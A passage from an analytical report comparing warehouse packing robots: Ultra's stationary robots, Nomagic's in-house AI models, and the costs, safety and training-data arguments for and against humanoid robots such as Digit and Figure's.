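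Nomagic, a Polish company, does the work most similar to Ultra's. Its robots also pack online orders in warehouses, but the company develops the AI as well. Kahn (2026) reports that it recently set up a laboratory under Markus Wulfmeier, a former Google DeepMind researcher, to work on new models for its robots. Nomagic said early use in warehouses had brought significant improvements.

With its own models, Nomagic doesn't have to worry about a supplier's prices or helping competitors through shared training data. It can also choose which problems to work on. If torn bags are its most common problem, its researchers can spend a month on them, whereas Physical Intelligence also has to serve laundries and factories.

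The disadvantage is the cost. Twenty researchers at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, before any computing. For Ultra, that would be a sixth of the Series A every year. A company working alone also has fewer kinds of recordings to train on. Physical Intelligence trains on many robots and tasks, and its work on homes and laundry can teach a model things about cloth that a packing robot would take a long time to encounter. Nomagic could get some of this benefit by starting from a model with open weights.

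It is too early to say which company chose better. Nomagic's claim of improvement and Ultra's figures both come from the companies themselves, which have not published results for the same kind of order. The most useful comparison would be orders packed per hour of human help, counting both remote pilots and warehouse staff. A robot with a slightly worse model could easily score higher on that measure if it has a better gripper or a machine that opens the bags for it.

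### The dispute over walking robots

Schwartz told Roberts that humanoid robots get most of the attention while other kinds are having more effect in the real world. Roberts largely agrees and mentions Exotec, a French company whose robots climb racks to fetch goods, and Amazon's warehouse machines. Both companies' non-humanoid robots have been useful for years.

Nexithon Technologies points out that people designed warehouses around human bodies, from the height of the shelves to the width of the aisles, so a humanoid robot could work there without rebuilding. This would be a real advantage in a 3PL, where a human packer also does jobs the OP1 can't, such as fetching the next cart, taking away finished parcels and helping unload when a truck arrives early.

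A walking robot could therefore be useful for more hours of the day. But Agility rents Digit for $8,500 a month, compared with the $4,500 assumed for Ultra's robot, so Digit would need to do almost twice as much useful work to be equally good value. That is plausible in a building with many small jobs, but not at a station that is busy all day.

Some of the best recent evidence for general-purpose robots comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids. It tested them on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the robots. The robots finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's results, as reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

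Going from 9 to 56 per cent in unfamiliar homes is impressive, and a home is much less orderly than a packing station. But the robots still failed in 44 per cent of trials, which would be far too many at a packing station. The comparison also provides little evidence about legs, because only the training data changed between the two versions. It is evidence for general-purpose models, which a stationary robot can also use.

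Supporters of humanoids can reply that a robot shaped like a person can learn more easily from recordings of people, which are far cheaper to collect than teleoperated demonstrations. That argument was strong when robots could learn only from bodies much like their own. But in December 2025, Physical Intelligence, whose robots are mostly arms on tables or wheeled bases, reported that the ability to learn robot tasks from videos of people emerges as models grow. If this ability keeps improving, the human shape will lose much of its advantage in training. Zhou Xian, the chief executive of Genesis AI, whose investors gave him $500 million, seems to think similarly, as he says he doesn't understand why robots need a head.

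A fixed base also has practical advantages for a packing robot. Roberts notes that humanoids are prone to falling over. When the power is cut, brakes hold an ordinary arm's joints in place, but a two-legged robot collapses, possibly onto the person who pressed the emergency button. Legs would also spend most of a packing shift just holding the robot up, which a base does without using power.

Hands probably matter more than legs for packing. Replacing the OP1's prongs with good fingers would let Ultra take on more clients than adding legs would.

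The case for stationary robots is weakest for the work between stations. If a cart lasts 12 minutes and takes two minutes to change, one worker can keep six robots supplied. At $26 an hour, that worker adds $750 a month to the cost of each robot on one shift, and $1,500 on two. A Digit shared among the same six robots would add about $1,420 if it worked as fast as a person. So a walking robot could make sense for moving carts on two shifts, even in a warehouse where stationary robots do all the packing. But it would have to compete with conveyors and with wheeled robots, which can also move carts and have no risk of falling over.

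Schwartz expects humanoids to need another five years to reach the kind of growth Ultra is seeing, though he has a stake in that estimate because he competes with them for customers and investors. If he is right, a robot that Ultra installs at the start of 2027 would earn back its hardware cost well before humanoids arrive in large numbers, by the autumn of 2029 on the earlier assumptions. One installed in 2030 would not yet have earned back its cost when they arrived, and Ultra would depend on customers still wanting a machine that only stands and packs.
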